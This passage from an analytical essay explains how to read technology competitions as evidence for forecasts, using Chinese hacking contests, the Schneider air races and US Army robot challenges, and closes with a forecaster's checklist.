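Chinese computer security contests are much harder to interpret than robot races, because organisers rarely publish anything like a finishing time. *Capture the (red) flag* (Cary and Benincasa, 2024) identifies 54 annual hacking contests. Nearly all are capture-the-flag contests, in which teams solve security problems or attack and defend prepared systems. Most draw between a few hundred and 2,000 people a year, but the largest, the Ministry of Public Security's Wangding Cup, has drawn more than 35,000.

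These totals overstate the number of hackers. If a team of ten enters twice and replaces two members in between, it adds 20 participants to the totals, although only 12 people took part. Cary and Benincasa could not remove such duplicates. They also consider the large number of national contests wasteful, so the number of events reflects official enthusiasm more than skill.

China's army, Ministry of State Security and Ministry of Public Security each sponsor at least one national student competition. In 2024, teams that reached the semifinals of one contest, the Information Security Ironman Triathlon, qualified for a national database of cybersecurity talent. Cary and Benincasa caution that the database may never have worked as planned.

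IntegrityTech, the company behind the Robot Hacking Games, also runs the simulated networks for at least 26 of the recurring contests. In September 2024 the FBI announced that it had taken over a network of hijacked devices that IntegrityTech ran. Cary and Benincasa point out that such a company can store contestants' attacks and study them later.

A 2018 Chinese government notice requires hackers to apply to the Ministry of Public Security before competing abroad and to report the flaws they find to "public security and other relevant departments". In 2021 the government extended this reporting duty to industry. A flaw that a foreign contest would pass to the software's maker for repair can therefore reach Chinese security agencies first.

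The Tianfu Cup began in Chengdu in 2018 as China's equivalent of Pwn2Own, a Canadian contest that pays researchers to break into widely used products. *How China's Cyber Ecosystem Feeds Off Its Superstar Hackers* (Uren, 2024, summarising research by Benincasa) reports that investigators later found attackers targeting Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority that the Chinese state represses, with an iPhone break-in method from the first Tianfu Cup. Employees of i-SOON, a hacking contractor, also believed that security agencies passed methods from the contest to firms like theirs.

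By 2023 the Cup's targets had shifted from Western products to Chinese ones. Uren thinks this partly reflects China's effort to replace foreign software, since finding flaws in domestic products helps secure them. Finding these flaws could also help the security services monitor people who use the products. Outsiders cannot tell from the list of targets which purpose matters more.

The research also suggests that forecasters should watch individuals. A job change by one top hacker may reveal more about a state's best hackers than a contest with 35,000 participants. From 2017 to 2020, one researcher helped find more than 60% of the Android flaws that one team at the security company Qihoo 360 reported to Google. When another researcher moved from Qihoo to the phone maker OPPO, Qihoo's reports fell and OPPO's rose.

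Outsiders can learn little about some contests. The Zhujian Cup, first held at the end of 2023, drew 200 students from 29 universities, but Cary and Benincasa found no accounts by participants. Students had to complete a political background check and promise to delete any data they took and any hidden access they left on the target system. Such a promise would be pointless in ordinary contests, which use closed practice networks. Cary and Benincasa suspect that the students may have attacked a real intelligence target, but say they have no conclusive proof.

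### When a country stops competing

Chinese teams won 13% of the prize money at Pwn2Own in 2014 and nearly 80% in 2017. Then the Chinese government barred them from foreign contests. Judged by Pwn2Own results, Chinese ability would have appeared to collapse the next year, although the researchers had lost none of their skill. When a country withdraws from a competition, forecasters should treat its absence as missing data, not as a decline in ability.

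The Chinese government probably banned its researchers from hacking contests because it valued the flaws they found more than the prizes and publicity. The contests cost little to enter and the Chinese teams were winning, so neither expense nor embarrassment explains the ban.

Withdrawal from an expensive contest is weaker evidence of secrecy, because governments often leave for ordinary reasons. All four main countries in the Schneider races missed at least one race for lack of money, time or a working aircraft. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that a government wants to hide what its teams know, and that such a government would withdraw half the time. If other governments withdraw one time in 20, a withdrawal raises the estimate to 71%. If they withdraw one time in four, it rises only to 33%.

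Official announcements can also mislead. In October 1929 the British Air Ministry said it would no longer enter the Schneider race, partly because it had collected enough data on high-speed flight. Hansard's *HC Deb 21 January 1931 vol 247 cc176-9* (1931) records a minister refusing even an offer of private money, on grounds of "policy and principle". Soon afterwards Lucy Houston, the widow of a shipping millionaire, guaranteed £100,000, and the government agreed to compete.

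According to Hansard's *HC Deb 11 February 1931 vol 248 c392* (1931), the racing unit's pilots had continued research with the racing seaplanes after the 1929 contest. A forecaster who took the government's announcement at face value would have wrongly concluded that the research programme had ended as well.

### US military contests in 2026

The US Army runs small contests partly to survey the market. Prizes in its xTech programme have totalled over $30 million across 45 competitions since 2018, or about $670,000 per competition, according to Hepburn (2025) in *xTechHumanoid competition militarizes humanoid technology for Soldiers*. An official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Army selects six winners in xTech AI Grand Challenge competition* says such contests give the government "deeper insight into the industry landscape".

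The US Army's humanoid robot competition, xTechHumanoid, offered up to $490,000 in prizes and up to $1.25 million for follow-on contracts. 商傳媒's *美國陸軍機器人競賽評選贏家 推進人形科技軍事探索* (2026) reports that the Army received 103 written proposals and chose ten finalists, nine of which demonstrated their technology at a Marine Corps base in Virginia in September 2026.

InternetUA's *Військові США обрали найкращих бойових роботів-гуманоїдів* (2026) names the five winners. Two supplied power systems, one made touch sensors for robot fingertips and one wrote command software. Only the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, whose team came second in DARPA's 2015 Robotics Challenge, won with a complete robot. The announced terms allowed prizes for up to two basic humanoid systems and three subsystems, so the judges must have changed that split or counted one of the other four products as a basic system.

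The Army seems to regard power as a main obstacle, since two winners work on it and the organisers plan to tackle it next. The contest is much weaker evidence of how good American humanoids are. Companies already under government contract for related work could not enter, so some of the strongest may have been absent. The contest was also open to foreign companies, and the reported results include no speeds or success rates to compare with Beijing's.

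The prizes are small, so what the Army does next matters more than who won. In March 2026 it tested ground robots in Vilseck, Germany. Defence Blog's *U.S. Army awards XTech win to ABRIS DG unmanned support vehicle* reports that ABRIS DG, as one of five winners, gained access to a ten-year contract through an Army marketplace. This access lets units buy a robot but does not oblige them to.

An earlier contest, xTechOverwatch, offers stronger evidence. Twenty companies each received $20,000 and the chance to compete for up to $2 million in prototype funding, according to the Bush Combat Development Complex, a Texas test centre. Defence Blog's *U.S. Army picks Overland AI for autonomous ground vehicles* reports that the Army then gave one contestant, Overland AI, a contract to supply self-driving vehicles to the 1st Cavalry Division. Soldiers will test the vehicles in the field, so the contract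 is a step towards regular use, but it is not a large purchase.

### A forecaster's checklist

These contests suggest five questions to ask before using a result in a forecast.

| Question | What to look for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Did the rules stay fixed? | Changes in tasks, scoring or human help | Beijing barred remote control from most athletics events in 2026 |
| Who entered, and who could not? | New competitors, travel bans and eligibility rules | The US Army excluded firms with related government contracts |
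| Who paid? | State money and how long it will last | American racing stopped when the government ended funding after 1926 |
| What is hidden? | Secrecy agreements, missing scores and flaws that go to the state first | The Zhujian Cup produced no accounts by participants |
| Do purchases follow? | Orders, repeat orders and equipment in regular use | The British Air Ministry ordered the Spitfire |

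The first two questions help a forecaster judge how much of a change in score comes from better technology. A simple test is to compare the same team's results across years in an event whose rules did not change. Tiangong Ultra's sprint results nearly allow this comparison, though it is unclear how much human help the robot had each year.

Funding and secrecy affect how to interpret a competition's next result. If a team depends on one government budget, forecasters should allow for the chance that the team will be missing from the next edition. If a state controls what contestants may publish, a lack of visible progress is weak evidence that they have made none.

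Government purchases appear later than competition results but are harder to stage, because a government that buys a machine in quantity has to deal with its faults. An order for a few dozen robots may still be another demonstration. Repeat orders from the same user are more convincing evidence that the machines are useful.

Going by the checklist, the winner of the 2027 humanoid half-marathon will probably beat 50 minutes 26 seconds, because better parts are spreading and the contest is still new, but the gain should be much smaller than in 2026. The result would be weak evidence of when factories or armies will use humanoids widely. A contest in work tasks, held under the same rules for two years, would be more useful, especially if the organisers published failures as well as winning times.

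Forecasters can learn from their mistakes only if they write down a probability before each event. Under the scoring rule of Stanford's prediction competition, someone who gives a 90% chance that the winner will beat the 2026 time scores a near-perfect 0.01 if that happens and 0.81 if it does not. One race is little evidence of a forecaster's skill, but a dozen events at each year's Games would soon show whether the forecasts were better than guessing.
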